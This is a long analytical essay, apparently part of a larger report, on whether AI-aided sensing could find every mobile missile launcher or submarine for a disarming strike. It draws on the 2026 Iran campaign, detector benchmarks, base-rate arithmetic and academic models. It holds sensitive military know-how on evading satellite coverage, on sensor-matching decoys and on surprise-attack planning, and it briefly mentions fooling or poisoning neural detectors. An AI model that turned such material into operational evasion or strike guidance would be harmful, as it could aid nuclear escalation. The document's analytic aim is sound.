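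Tunnels are harder to classify. A searcher may know where a tunnel complex is but not how many launchers it holds or which chamber they are in, for the same reasons that North Korea's underground sites are hard to assess. If planners had known exactly which chambers held launchers, they could have used their few bunker busters on those. After a strike, a satellite image can show that rubble has blocked an entrance, but not whether the launcher behind it still works. This is largely why American and Israeli counts could differ by a quarter of the force or more.

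Sealing an entrance might be good enough in a conventional war, since it stops launches while aircraft deal with other targets. In a disarming strike, it would be a poor substitute for destroying the missiles. If the missiles behind the rubble had carried nuclear warheads, Iran could have used them after a few weeks.

### Whether this hunt did better than the one in 1991

Fabian Hoffmann, a missile researcher at the Oslo Nuclear Project, makes the best-known case that the 2026 hunt for Iran's mobile launchers worked. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, he thinks Israel's campaign of June 2025 was arguably the first to destroy mobile launchers from the air at scale. The 2026 hunt appears to have done so on a larger scale. He points to dozens of American and Israeli videos of launchers being hit, and to Iranian salvos that were smaller, less coordinated and more unevenly spaced than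 in 2025.

The launch figures fit his view. The United States said Iranian launches fell by almost 90% in the first four days of the war. Iran aimed as many as 165 ballistic missiles at the United Arab Emirates on the first day and seven on the following Thursday. Iraq's launches fell less steeply in 1991.

Iran also almost certainly lost more launchers than Iraq did in 1991, when the coalition may have destroyed a handful or none. Even if the leaked May estimate is right and Iran started with only 400 launchers, it lost about 120.

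However, the fall in launches greatly overstates the loss of launchers. If half of the launchers survived to early April while launches were down 90%, each surviving launcher was firing about a fifth as often as before (0.1 ÷ 0.5). Some launchers were behind rubble, some crews were presumably waiting for the drones to leave, and Hoffmann himself thinks the strikes had disrupted Iran's command system. The strikes suppressed launches, as in 1991, and much of Iran's ability to fire returned when the pressure eased. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, was still citing the 90% fall as a sign of success on 19 March.

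Iranian crews hid, fired and drove away much as Iraqi crews had, and they also had deep tunnels. Without inspections on the ground, nobody can say how many of the 300 vehicles Israel counted were decoys.

The first day is the most relevant to a disarming strike. The attackers had studied Iran's launcher bases and dispersal routes before the war, had bombed some of the same sites eight months earlier, and chose when to begin. They hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and Iran still fired up to 165 ballistic missiles at just one of its neighbours. The attackers had other priorities that day, including Iran's leaders and air defences, so a strike aimed only at launchers might have done better. Launches fell steeply over the following days, but by then a nuclear-armed country would already have retaliated.

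Hoffmann attributes the hunt's success mainly to pre-war intelligence and to drones that waited above Iranian tunnels. The drones could wait there because Iran's air defences had failed, after Israel destroyed many of them in 2025. An attacker could not count on the same conditions against Russia or China.

AI may have improved both, but nobody can yet isolate its contribution. Drones, satellites, air control and pre-war intelligence had also improved since 1991. Maven is an American system, but the claim of 300 launchers comes from Israel, and public accounts do not show how many of those launchers Maven helped to find. Measuring its effect would require records of which launchers the software detected before any person did, how many harmless trucks it flagged, and how much time it saved between a sighting and a strike. Neither government has published such records.

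### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Medill estimates that 156 people died, including at least 120 pupils and 26 teachers, while Klare puts the toll at over 170. The building had once been part of a military base. According to the American military's preliminary findings, officers worked out where to aim using outdated military maps, which did not show that the building had become a school long ago.

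It is unclear whether AI contributed to the error. Klare writes that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. He also reports that American officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed people who had failed to update the maps. Outdated maps would also have misled a targeting cell of 2,000 people.

Software can make such a mistake harder to notice, because an old record shown on the same screen as live video may look just as current. The pace also leaves little time to question each target. If a team of 20, like the one in the army's exercises, had checked 1,000 targets in 24 hours without sleeping, it could have spent about 29 minutes of one person's time on each. The real staff was presumably larger, and planners had probably chosen many of the targets long before. But Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a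 London research institute, warns that approval could become a formality if people get used to trusting the machine. Cooper confirmed in May that his command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one.

Software could also have prevented the strike. Machines are good at dull work like comparing a recent picture of every site with its database entry, and a school has visible signs, such as children arriving in the morning. But someone has to decide to run that check before the strike, and to remove a target when the result is doubtful.

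Nobody knows how common such errors were. The New York Times found that the bombing had damaged 22 schools and 17 medical facilities, but some of these may have been near genuine targets. Cooper told senators that his command had one active investigation into civilian casualties and had not looked into other allegations.

The school bombing in Minab was a false alarm, but outdated records can also cause misses, for instance if a warehouse has become a missile store since the last check. A miss like that may go unnoticed until a missile comes out of the store, whereas the error in bombing a school is exposed within hours.

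### Uranium that nobody can locate

The IAEA has not verified Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium since the bombing began on 13 June 2025. Its last estimate, for that day, was 440.9 kilograms, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Some of this material was close to weapons grade. The agency knew far more about the stockpile when inspectors could verify it.

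An enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025 is also missing. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing stopped them. Diplomats have said they believe it is in a tunnel network there, which was one of the targets. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report of 13 November in which the agency says it does not know the plant's exact location or "whether it contains nuclear material".

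In July Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, told the Russian state outlet Sputnik that the IAEA believed the uranium was still at Iran's nuclear facilities (*IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, 2026), but inspectors had no way of testing this. On 18 November he said the agency could not determine the uranium's location or condition without access to the sites, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Глава МАГАТЭ заявил* (2026). The only Iranian site the agency had inspected in the previous three months was the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

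The uranium is a much harder target than a launcher, which can be 20 metres long and has to come into the open to fire. The whole stock, as uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges use, would weigh about 650 kilograms and fill about 0.13 cubic metres, not counting its containers. An ordinary truck could carry it. Continuous satellite coverage might show every truck that left Isfahan, and software could follow them all, but the pictures would not show which one held the uranium.

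The use of information for targeting has also made inspections harder to arrange. Iran refuses to admit inspectors to the bombed sites until the war is over, and a deputy foreign minister said the main purpose of requests for access was to find out how well American weapons had worked. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* quotes an Iranian statement arguing that there was no guarantee that the United States would not use inspectors' findings for further attacks. The statement also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. The United States offers this reward to human sources even though it has some of the most advanced surveillance in the world.

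## Tests of machines that look for weapons

Nobody outside the American and Israeli governments can say how many Iranian launchers the targeting software missed. In a controlled test, researchers can count the misses because people have already labelled what each picture shows.

### How a detector learns

Most modern detectors are neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers feed the network pictures that people have labelled, for example as "launcher" or "no launcher". The network gives each picture a score between 0 and 1, and a training program adjusts the numbers to bring the score closer to the right label. The engineers then test the network on labelled pictures that it wasn't trained on. To search a region, the software cuts a large image into small overlapping squares, scores each square, and raises an alarm wherever the score passes a chosen threshold.

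The pictures may be ordinary photographs or radar images. Synthetic aperture radar sends out pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and builds an image from the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud.

Recall is the share of real targets that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real. Lowering the threshold for an alarm usually raises recall and reduces precision. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a poor measure when targets are rare. If a country has 100 launchers and a million trucks, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate but has a recall of zero. *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) reports an accuracy of at least 95% on mobile objects, including small ones such as excavators. An intelligence service would also need to know how many false alarms such a detector raises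 over a whole province.

### The search for Chinese missile sites

*Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017) reports an early test at the University of Missouri, a search of about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China for air-defence sites. The researchers had only 94 training examples of Chinese sites, all from outside the search area. They rotated, mirrored and shifted these images to make nearly 900,000 variants, and started from neural networks already trained on 1.2 million everyday photographs.

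The software cut the region into 19.7 million overlapping squares and reduced them to about 2,100 candidate locations. People then accepted or rejected each candidate. For comparison, three students with some experience with satellite images searched the whole region by eye.

| Searchers | Average time | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three students searching by eye | 60 hours | 85% | 95% |
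| Four beginners checking the software's list | 42 minutes | 86% | 95% |
| Two experienced people checking the list | 43 minutes | 94% | 100% |

The software saved a great deal of labour, even counting about 13 hours of computing. It also flagged two sites that were missing from the public list the team had started with, both of which the students had also found by eye. One had a layout unlike any other Chinese site in the data.

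However, nobody who used the list could find more than 15 of the 16 sites in the region. The network had given the missing site a score of 99.999%, but it had raised no alarm in the neighbouring squares, and a later step in the program discarded isolated alarms as probable errors. People who check a machine's alarms can remove false ones, but they can't restore a target that the machine has dropped. They can also reject real targets, as one beginner did with four sites on the list.

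The unchecked list contained about 2,100 candidates, of which 15 were real sites, a precision of under 1%. Precision this low is normal for a search over a large area. *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020) calculates that a detector with 99% accuracy would make about 88,000 errors in 10,000 square kilometres of sharp satellite imagery.

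The 2020 team, which included some of the same researchers, searched the region again with a better network. They also trained separate detectors for a site's launch pads, missiles, launch vehicles and groups of vehicles, and a program then combined the results.

| Method | Real sites on the list, out of 16 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 network | 15 | about 2,060 | 0.7% |
| 2020 network alone | 16 | 338 | 4.5% |
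| 2020 network with parts, best balance of recall and precision | 15 | 11 | 58% |
| 2020 network with parts, keeping every site | 16 | 39 | 29% |

In three years the team cut false alarms by a factor of more than 50 without losing a site. Finding all 16 sites still produced more than three times as many false alarms as the method with the best balance. The results with parts probably overstate performance somewhat, because the team tried over 200 combinations and reported the ones that did best on these 16 sites.

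### Why a launcher is harder than a site

A typical air-defence site has four to six launch pads in a ring around a command post, with roads connecting them, and stays in place for years. In a photograph where each pixel covers one square metre, a site 250 metres across fills about 49,000 pixels. A launcher 20 metres long and 3 metres wide fills about 60, and it looks much like other large trucks.

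The Missouri detection rates for launch vehicles are high, but the setting made the vehicles unusually easy to detect. In tests on small labelled pictures, Cannaday and colleagues' detector found 99.7% of them. That share fell to 97.5% when the researchers added missiles and empty launch pads as examples of what the detector should ignore. In the regional search, they counted a vehicle only if it was within 150 metres of a suspected site, so they never tested whether the detector could pick out a launcher on a road.

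The search also did not show which sites had missiles, so a search like this could find every site without locating the missiles. Marcum and colleagues included inactive sites in their data because crews move launchers between sites or store them in nearby buildings, and a single photograph often cannot show whether a site is in use.

The largest public test of recognising vehicles by radar, *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), gives a better idea of the difficulty. The researchers used a radar on a drone to collect 194,324 images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory area and woodland, and on bare soil and sandstone. They wanted to replace a set of American images from the 1990s, which shows ten types of military vehicle, mostly on flat grass, and on which programs now score nearly 99%. Ten programs had to name the vehicle type in the new images.

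| Difference between training and test images | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, apart from random selection | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Orientation of the radar waves | 84.6% |
| How steeply the radar looked down | 43.1% |
| Terrain | 33.6% |
| Which side of the vehicle the radar saw | 29.0% |

In the terrain test, the programs learned from vehicles on sandstone and bare soil and then had to recognise the same types in the city, the factory area and the woodland. The program that scored 96.4% under familiar conditions scored 19.5% on the unfamiliar terrain, and only 2.7% in woodland, about what random guessing among 40 types would give. The best program on unfamiliar terrain ranked only fifth under familiar conditions, so a searcher who relied on the familiar-condition scores could easily have chosen the wrong one.

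These figures don't measure the chance of spotting a missile launcher. Naming one of 40 types is harder than telling a large launcher from a family car, and many of the errors were presumably confusions between similar vehicles. None of the programs was a large general-purpose model of the kind now in use, and a current system might do better. But the drone's radar could resolve details of 12 to 15 centimetres from a few hundred metres up. Liu and colleagues note that the main satellite radar collections have resolutions coarser than a metre, which makes vehicles hard to identify in complicated scenes.

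Fixing this by training on every kind of terrain and from every angle, as in the 96.4% test, requires access to the vehicles. The team took six months to collect the images and about four months to label them, using vehicles it could park wherever it liked. A state searching for another country's launchers cannot arrange them in that country's forests and photograph them.

Terrain and angle matter so much partly because a small change in viewing angle can change which parts of a vehicle reflect radar most strongly, and nearby trees and buildings add their own echoes or block the vehicle's (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025). *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, their review of about 260 contributions, also lists camouflage among the conditions that still make recognition unreliable. Researchers have known about the camouflage problem since at least the 1990s, when an early American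 system built at Lincoln Laboratory had separate detection scores for camouflaged and uncamouflaged targets.

### False alarms among a million trucks

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms when its targets are rare. Suppose a country has 100 launchers among a million similar trucks. A detector finds 99% of the launchers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the trucks. It raises 99 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only 9% of its alarms are real (99 ÷ 1,099).

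A second sensor can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose the first sensor is a camera and the second is a radar with the same error rates, and a truck that looks like a launcher on camera is no more likely than any other truck to look like one on radar. If the searcher accepts only vehicles that both sensors flag, the million trucks produce about one false alarm (1,000,000 × 0.001²). About 98 launchers pass both tests, so 99% of the alarms are real.

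As in the example of the biological institutes, requiring both sensors to agree lowers the chance of flagging every weapon, here from 37% with one sensor to 13% for all 100 launchers. Pursuing every vehicle that either sensor flags raises the chance to 99%, but it also means pursuing about 2,000 harmless trucks.

The calculation depends on the two sensors making independent errors, but a good decoy is designed to cause the same error in both. Suppose the hider adds 500 decoys and the searcher again accepts only vehicles that both sensors flag.

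| Decoys | Launchers flagged, out of 100 | Trucks flagged | Decoys flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| 500 that match a launcher on one sensor only | 98 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 98% |
| 500 that match a launcher on both sensors | 98 | 1 | 490 | 17% |

A second sensor can expose a crude decoy but does almost nothing against one that matches a launcher on both sensors. A third sensor that measures something else might help until the hider copies that signature too. Sharper pictures would add little against decoys as good as Iraq's best ones in 1991. Engineers could train a network to tell decoys from launchers if they had labelled pictures of the decoys, but a sensible hider would keep some types out of sight until they were needed.

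An attacker with enough weapons could strike all 589 flagged vehicles and hit the same 98 launchers as before, because the decoys in this example do not hide any launchers. Decoys therefore protect launchers mainly when the attacker is short of weapons or time. The United States, for example, was short of some munitions in Iran. Decoys also make damage assessment harder, as they did in 1991.

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* describes two ways to deceive the software itself: inputs that make a neural network misidentify an object with high confidence, and tampering with training data so that a network learns the wrong thing. In 2019 there was no complete defence against such inputs. Zhou and colleagues still list deliberate interference among the unsolved problems of radar recognition.

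### Does a lack of pictures protect launchers?

*Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?* (Loss and Johnson, 2019) makes the best-known argument that these problems will preserve nuclear deterrence. It starts with the shortage of labelled images of mobile missile launchers. There are many more of commercial trucks, so a network can score well in training by almost never identifying anything as a launcher, and it will then miss real ones. Engineers could add synthetic images, such as digitally altered pictures of launchers, but trucks that resemble the synthetic launchers would then set off false alarms.

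Their other arguments would apply even with plenty of pictures. A vehicle's shape in a photograph does not always reveal whether it carries a nuclear missile. Machine learning always involves a compromise between fitting the training data too closely and missing real patterns, so some error will remain. Opponents will change their vehicles' appearance or hiding methods. A disarming strike happens only once, so nobody can test the software under real conditions beforehand. Loss and Johnson conclude that AI cannot reach the near-perfect performance that such a strike requires, though they concede that a leader with too much faith in missile defence might accept less.

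Three weeks later, Kallenborn (2019) replied in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real* that software does not have to work alone. Spies and intercepts can narrow the search, drones with different sensors can reduce false alarms, and analysts can check the results. Drones can also collect training pictures. He cites reported drone sightings over an American submarine base, though nobody has said publicly who flew them. Because such collections are secret, outsiders cannot tell how scarce the data is.

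Kallenborn also argues that AI only has to create a brief window in which an attack could succeed, because the attacker can wait for a day when it happens to know where all the weapons are. This is a good answer to the objection that the software would have to perform perfectly all the time. But the attacker must also know that the window has opened, and Kallenborn accepts that a careful state would not strike until it was confident of this. To be confident, it would need good reason to think that no launcher was missing from its list.

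The argument that there were too few pictures to train a detector was already weaker in 2019 than it looked, because the Missouri team had trained a useful one from 94 examples in 2017. The team supplemented these with altered copies of real pictures, a simple kind of synthetic data. They also used four negative examples for every positive one, so the network could not do well by ignoring the rare class. Engineers can get a similar effect by penalising a missed launcher more heavily than a false alarm.

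Newer methods have weakened the argument further. The program that did best under familiar conditions in the *ATRNet-STAR* tests had first learned general features from unlabelled radar images. Liu and colleagues also found that training programs on their images of civilian vehicles greatly helped them recognise other ground vehicles and aircraft from only five examples of each type. A state with a few good pictures of a launcher could therefore probably build a much better detector today than in 2019.

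Fully simulated images have helped less. A computer model of a vehicle can produce them easily and from any angle, but Zhou and colleagues report that simulated radar images still differ enough from real ones to limit their direct use. The differences include the background, the way parts of the vehicle reflect the pulses, and the grainy noise typical of radar. Better simulation may remove these differences, at least for a vehicle whose shape and materials the searcher knows well.

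The theoretical part of the argument is overstated. It may be true that every detector makes some errors, but the success of a disarming strike depends on how many. No general theorem rules out a miss rate of one in 2,000, which would give a 95% chance of finding all of 100 launchers. The argument about unfamiliar conditions still holds. The pre-trained program that did so well with familiar images lost four-fifths of its accuracy on new terrain, and nobody can test it against tactics that the hider is saving for a war.

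### Hiders who adapt and targets on no list

In the public tests, the targets stay the same while engineers improve the software. A real opponent can adapt to the software, and the searcher may not notice, because a launcher that the detector no longer recognises produces no alarm. During a war, analysts can estimate precision by inspecting a sample of the flagged vehicles. They cannot estimate recall this way, because they would need a sample of the launchers they missed.

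The tests also include no surprises comparable to Soviet biological weapons or North Korea's first centrifuge hall. Every vehicle in the 40-type test belonged to a type the programs had been trained on. A standard classifier has to assign each vehicle to one of its existing types, so it would label a new launcher as some familiar truck. Liu and colleagues list recognizing unknown types as future work. Software could instead flag every unusual vehicle, but in a country with a million trucks, that would include many oddly modified farm and construction vehicles.

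Even in the Missouri search, the researchers had to infer the true number of sites. They were "extremely confident" that there were 16, because several people had searched independently and agreed. This is reasonable for open-air sites 200 metres across. But all the searchers had the same kind of pictures, and nearly all had the same briefing on what a site looks like, so their agreement is little evidence that no other sites were hidden under a roof or built to a different plan. Searchers can also lose track of a mobile launcher between pictures.

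Real operations don't always provide a test either. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, 15 American intelligence agencies and military commands worked together to map the roads and hiding places that Scud launchers might use, according to a study quoted in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (Loss 2019). Iraq had no Scuds left, so nobody learned whether the preparations would have worked.

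A state could run a better test by hiding its own launchers from its own software and letting the crews change their methods after each round. It would learn a lot about which tricks work, but it would struggle to show that the software was good enough for a disarming strike. The best Missouri method found 16 targets out of 16, but its true recall could still be as low as 83% at the usual 95% confidence level. To show with the same confidence that the software misses no more than one launcher in 2,000, it would have to find about 6,000 in a row (0.9995^6,000 ≈ 0.05), all hidden as well as the enemy's.

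## Models and forecasts of a complete search

Forecasts of a complete search rely on calculation because no state can rehearse a search for thousands of launchers hidden as an enemy would hide them. For mobile launchers, the calculation starts with how far a launcher can drive while nobody is watching it.

### How far a launcher can go unseen

A launcher that drives at speed *v* and stays unseen for a time *t* can be anywhere within a distance *vt* of its last known position. The searcher must therefore search a circle of area π(*vt*)², as the pilots hunting Scuds did in 1991. An attacker with enough nuclear weapons could bombard the whole circle instead. The table assumes a speed of 40 km/h and, for illustration, warheads that each destroy any launcher within 5 kilometres.

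| Time unseen | Radius of circle | Area | Minimum warheads to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 km² | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 6.7 km | 140 km² | 2 |
| 24 minutes | 16 km | 800 km² | 11 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,260 km² | 16 |
| 60 minutes | 40 km | 5,030 km² | 64 |

The area a launcher could have reached between observations grows with the square of both the time elapsed and its speed. A gap six times as long makes the area 36 times as large, and raising the speed from 40 to 60 km/h more than doubles it.

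The launcher can also keep driving while the warhead is in flight. A land-based missile takes a little under 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, according to 80,000 Hours. Even if a satellite saw the launcher as the attacker fired, the launcher could be almost 20 kilometres away by the time the warhead landed. Pimpale suggests firing from submarines near the defender's coast, which could hit inland targets in under ten minutes and would shrink the area the launcher could reach to 140 square kilometres. Redirecting the warhead in flight would be another solution, but Press explains that American nuclear missiles generally do not rely on outside signals, partly because an enemy could use such a link to corrupt the weapon.

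The circle assumes that the launcher can drive in a straight line in any direction. If it is on a single road with no junctions, a 30-minute gap leaves 40 kilometres of road to search and a five-minute gap leaves about 7, so the search grows only in proportion to the delay. Each junction brings the search area closer to the full circle. Mountain roads help the searcher by slowing the launcher down, but mountains can also block the searcher's radar. If the road is 1.5 times as long as the straight-line distance, the 30-minute area falls from 1,260 to about 560 square kilometres.

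Tunnels make a short gap in surveillance much worse for the searcher. If a satellite watches a launcher drive into a tunnel with exits on both sides of a ridge, then loses sight of the exits for half an hour, the launcher may still be inside or up to 20 kilometres from either exit. Decoys add to the problem. If each of 20 launchers has nine convincing decoys, the searcher has 200 circles where a launcher might be. With five-minute gaps, the attacker then needs at least 200 warheads instead of 20.

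### Watching North Korea's roads

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, examined a hypothetical American-led operation against North Korea's mobile missiles. They assumed that the launchers stay in hardened shelters in peacetime and that some disperse in a conflict. They used a digital map of the country's roads and mountains to calculate how much of the road network various sensors could see.

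| Sensors | Share of roads covered | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Radar satellite on a typical useful pass | 90% | It soon passes out of view |
| Four drones circling 80 km outside the country | 54% | Mountains and distance hide the rest |
| Four stealthy drones over the country | 84% | Another sensor has to tell them where to look |
| Both groups of drones | 97% | The same, for roads that the outer drones cannot see |

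Lieber and Press counted 20 military and intelligence radar satellites belonging to the United States and its allies. Each makes about 2.5 useful passes a day. If the governments shared all their data, a launcher crew might have as little as 24 minutes between passes. The satellites can detect moving vehicles, but when they do, their resolution is only good enough to show that something is the size of a truck. A stealthy drone would then fly closer to identify it. Lieber and Press counted a road as covered if a drone could get within 50 kilometres of it in five minutes.

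The 97% is a share of roads, not launchers, and some launchers would be in tunnels or under bridges. The outer drones also cannot see 46% of the roads. On those roads, the stealthy drones depend on a satellite that may not return for 24 minutes, or on sensors hidden on the ground beforehand. The stealthy drones are useful only as long as North Korea's air defences do not shoot them down.

These results do not carry over to larger countries. Ludvik (2017) points this out in *Article Review 88*, and Lieber and Press concede it in a footnote. China, for example, has about 80 times North Korea's area and much better air defences.

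Lieber and Press expect searchers to become better at finding weapons, even after the hiders respond. A state that hunts nuclear weapons is usually richer than its target. The target has to defeat satellites, drones, ground sensors and hacking all at once, and many of its countermeasures create new weaknesses. For example, crews that avoid coastal roads escape the outer drones but crowd into a smaller area. These are good reasons to think that hiding will become harder, but they do not show that a searcher would find every launcher. Lieber and Press themselves call intelligence on mobile targets the biggest remaining obstacle to a disarming strike.

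### Moving only when nobody is looking

Satellites follow predictable orbits, so a launcher's crew can drive during each 24-minute gap in coverage and hide before the next pass. The Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021), an unsigned proposal with tentative findings, argues that earlier work had underrated the problem of repeated moves. At 40 km/h a launcher covers 16 kilometres in 24 minutes. After three such moves it could be anywhere within 48 kilometres of its starting point, an area of about 7,200 square kilometres. No satellite would have detected it on the road, and it would stay lost for as long as it could hide.

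The crew would need accurate satellite timetables and a hiding place at the end of each drive, but it could drive during the longest gaps between passes. If passes came at random and averaged 24 minutes apart, about one gap in seven would last longer than 48 minutes.

An attacker has to track the whole force continuously for days or weeks before a strike. The Stanton Foundation proposal describes the attacker's knowledge as a map of probabilities. Each sighting concentrates the probability in one place, each search that finds nothing rules out some routes, and each gap in coverage spreads the probability out again. At night and in cloudy weather, the attacker has to rely on radar satellites alone. One radar mode detects only moving vehicles, and another covers only a small area. If the hider defeats the radar, the other satellites cannot replace it.

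MacDonald's 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, modelled this problem in more detail. He designed several satellite constellations, simulated how often they would detect launchers, and calculated how many weapons an attacker would need to cover the remaining uncertainty. He found that tracking would require at least 50 radar satellites, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars, and that cheap or already available countermeasures could defeat such a system. He concluded that current and future radar constellations were unlikely to make mobile missiles vulnerable.

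MacDonald disagrees with Lieber and Press more about how crews will behave than about what satellites can see. Lieber and Press show that crews that drive around as usual would be in serious danger, while MacDonald assumes that crews plan every move around the satellites. Real crews probably fall in between, since even crews who expect to be hunted can be predictable, as the *Batfish* case showed.

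The number of satellites is the weaker part of MacDonald's argument, because it depends on cost. If 50 satellites cost $250 billion, the same money would buy 5,000 at a hundredth of the price. That many satellites would close the gaps in coverage, and crews would lose their safest times to move. Decoys, jamming and tunnels would still work, because they do not depend on those gaps.

### How much of China's arsenal would survive

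In other models, analysts assign a probability of detection, without modeling how a searcher finds each launcher, and calculate how much of the force survives. *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) does this for a hypothetical Soviet attack on China in 1984 and hypothetical American attacks in 2000 and 2010, and finds that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" in all three cases. China apparently thought that even uncertain retaliation would deter an attack, which puts it among the optimists about small arsenals.

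CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, written after Israel's 2025 campaign against Iran, applies Wu's model to China's forces in 2025 and to a projected force in 2035. China is building about 350 new missile silos, but they are clearly visible in satellite images. The model predicts that none would survive an American attack today and that only two or three missiles would survive one in 2035. It also predicts that very few mobile missiles would survive an attack in peacetime, because their garrisons are fixed targets. In the 2030s, up to 22 launchers would survive if they had dispersed to underground sites on high alert, with fewer than 30 working warheads.

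These results are bad for China, but they fall far short of a complete search. Thirty warheads of 425 kilotons each would devastate American cities. Suppose an attacker faces 100 launchers and has an independent 80% chance of destroying each one. On average 20 would survive, and the chance that none would is about one in five billion. An analyst can correctly call such a force highly vulnerable even though a disarming strike against it would almost certainly fail.

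The silo figures also assume that China does not launch its missiles before the attacking warheads arrive. CSIS notes that China has only three early-warning satellites, which makes a quick launch difficult today, though this could change by 2035. The attack would also use a great many American warheads, including some that Washington would want to keep in reserve against Russia.

In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) examined whether a proposed American constellation of radar satellites could follow China's DF-31 launchers. He thought fairly simple countermeasures would probably prevent continuous tracking. But he did not think this guaranteed that the missiles would survive, because the United States had enough warheads to attack large areas without knowing exactly where the launchers were. Cuts in the American arsenal would therefore protect the launchers much as better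 hiding would.

### Submarines in a more transparent ocean

A submarine moves more slowly than a launcher but can go in almost any direction and stay hidden for months. One day after it was last detected, a submarine travelling at 10 km/h could be anywhere in an area of about 180,000 square kilometres. Seawater blocks nearly all radar and other electromagnetic waves, so searchers depend mainly on sound.

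*The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) warns that new sensors and large-scale data analysis may expose submarines as well as mobile missiles, leaving states unable to guarantee retaliation. Lieber and Press list several candidates, including better sonar, laser detection and underwater drones that could follow a submarine for weeks or months. Press adds quantum sensors, which even sceptics expect to be fairly mature in about a decade. Satellites might also detect the faint wake a submarine leaves on the surface. AI could combine these weak signals to find a pattern that no single sensor shows.

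According to 80,000 Hours, the defence analyst Tom Stefanick expects ballistic missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least the next 20 years. Winter-Levy gives several reasons to agree. Submarines are getting quieter and the oceans noisier. Underwater drones have limited endurance and cannot communicate over long distances without revealing themselves. A country hiding its submarines can also sabotage sensors near its own coast or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

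The number of underwater drones needed to watch an ocean depends heavily on how far away each can detect a submarine. At a range of 5 kilometres, watching 10 million square kilometres would take at least 127,000 drones. If better processing raised the range to 20 kilometres, about 8,000 would be enough. AI could plausibly make that improvement by picking out fainter sounds. But if submarines became quiet enough to cut the range back to 5 kilometres, the search would again need at least 127,000 drones.

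A searcher could avoid watching the whole ocean by waiting outside the enemy's ports and following each submarine as it leaves. This might take only a few drones per submarine, but the drones would have to keep up with it, refuel, and survive in waters that the enemy's navy controls.

Submarines from different countries differ so much in noise that a single forecast for all of them is misleading. CSIS describes China's Type 094 as two orders of magnitude noisier than American and Russian missile submarines. China keeps one of its six Type 094s at sea at a time, and a searcher who could follow it would still have made little progress against the American fleet. Stefanick's forecast seems reasonable for the quietest submarines if detection improves gradually. It could prove wrong if AI produces decades of progress in undersea sensing within a few years, although AI might also speed up work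 on quieter submarines.

### The case for a surprise attack

Pimpale makes a strong case that far more capable AI could overcome past obstacles. He imagines that in the mid-2030s either the United States or China is well ahead of the other in AI. To develop and build weapons much faster and more cheaply, the leading country needs only AI workers that can do most programming, engineering design and project management, not a superintelligent system.

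Pimpale expects AI to complete multi-day tasks on its own in the early 2030s. This may be too cautious, since by late 2026 the best agents could already do many software jobs that take a skilled programmer a full day. Designing and testing physical equipment may be slower. Pimpale acknowledges that AI would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments, and the country would also have to build and launch the satellites and interceptors.

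His attack would come without warning in peacetime, when Russian and Chinese mobile launchers would be in their garrisons, bombers on their airfields, and most submarines in port. The attacker would already know where nearly all the weapons were and would have to search for only a handful of submarines at sea instead of hundreds of moving targets.

An attacker is much more likely to find every target when there are few of them. If the enemy has five submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of finding each one, the attacker has a 77% chance of finding them all. With a 99% chance of finding each target, the chance of finding all five submarines rises to 95%, compared with 37% for finding all of 100 dispersed launchers.

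Pimpale also suggests ways to keep the enemy from launching its missiles as soon as it detects an attack. Submarine-launched missiles or weapons in orbit could hit their targets before leaders had assessed the warning and ordered a response, which would take at least 15 minutes. Cyberattacks or a strike on the leaders could delay the response further. But killing the leaders may not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders carry sealed letters from the prime minister that tell them what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, according to 80,000 Hours, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could trigger retaliation if an attack destroyed its leadership.

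A recent attack on weapons at known bases gives Pimpale some support. After 18 months of preparation, Ukraine smuggled small drones into Russia in cargo trucks and struck 40 aircraft, including bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Experts cited by CSIS estimated that the strikes may have damaged or destroyed up to 70% of Russia's operational strategic bombers. The attack surprised a country that was already at war. But even by the highest estimate, 30% of the bombers remained in service, so an attack that relied on surprise alone would have failed as a disarming strike.

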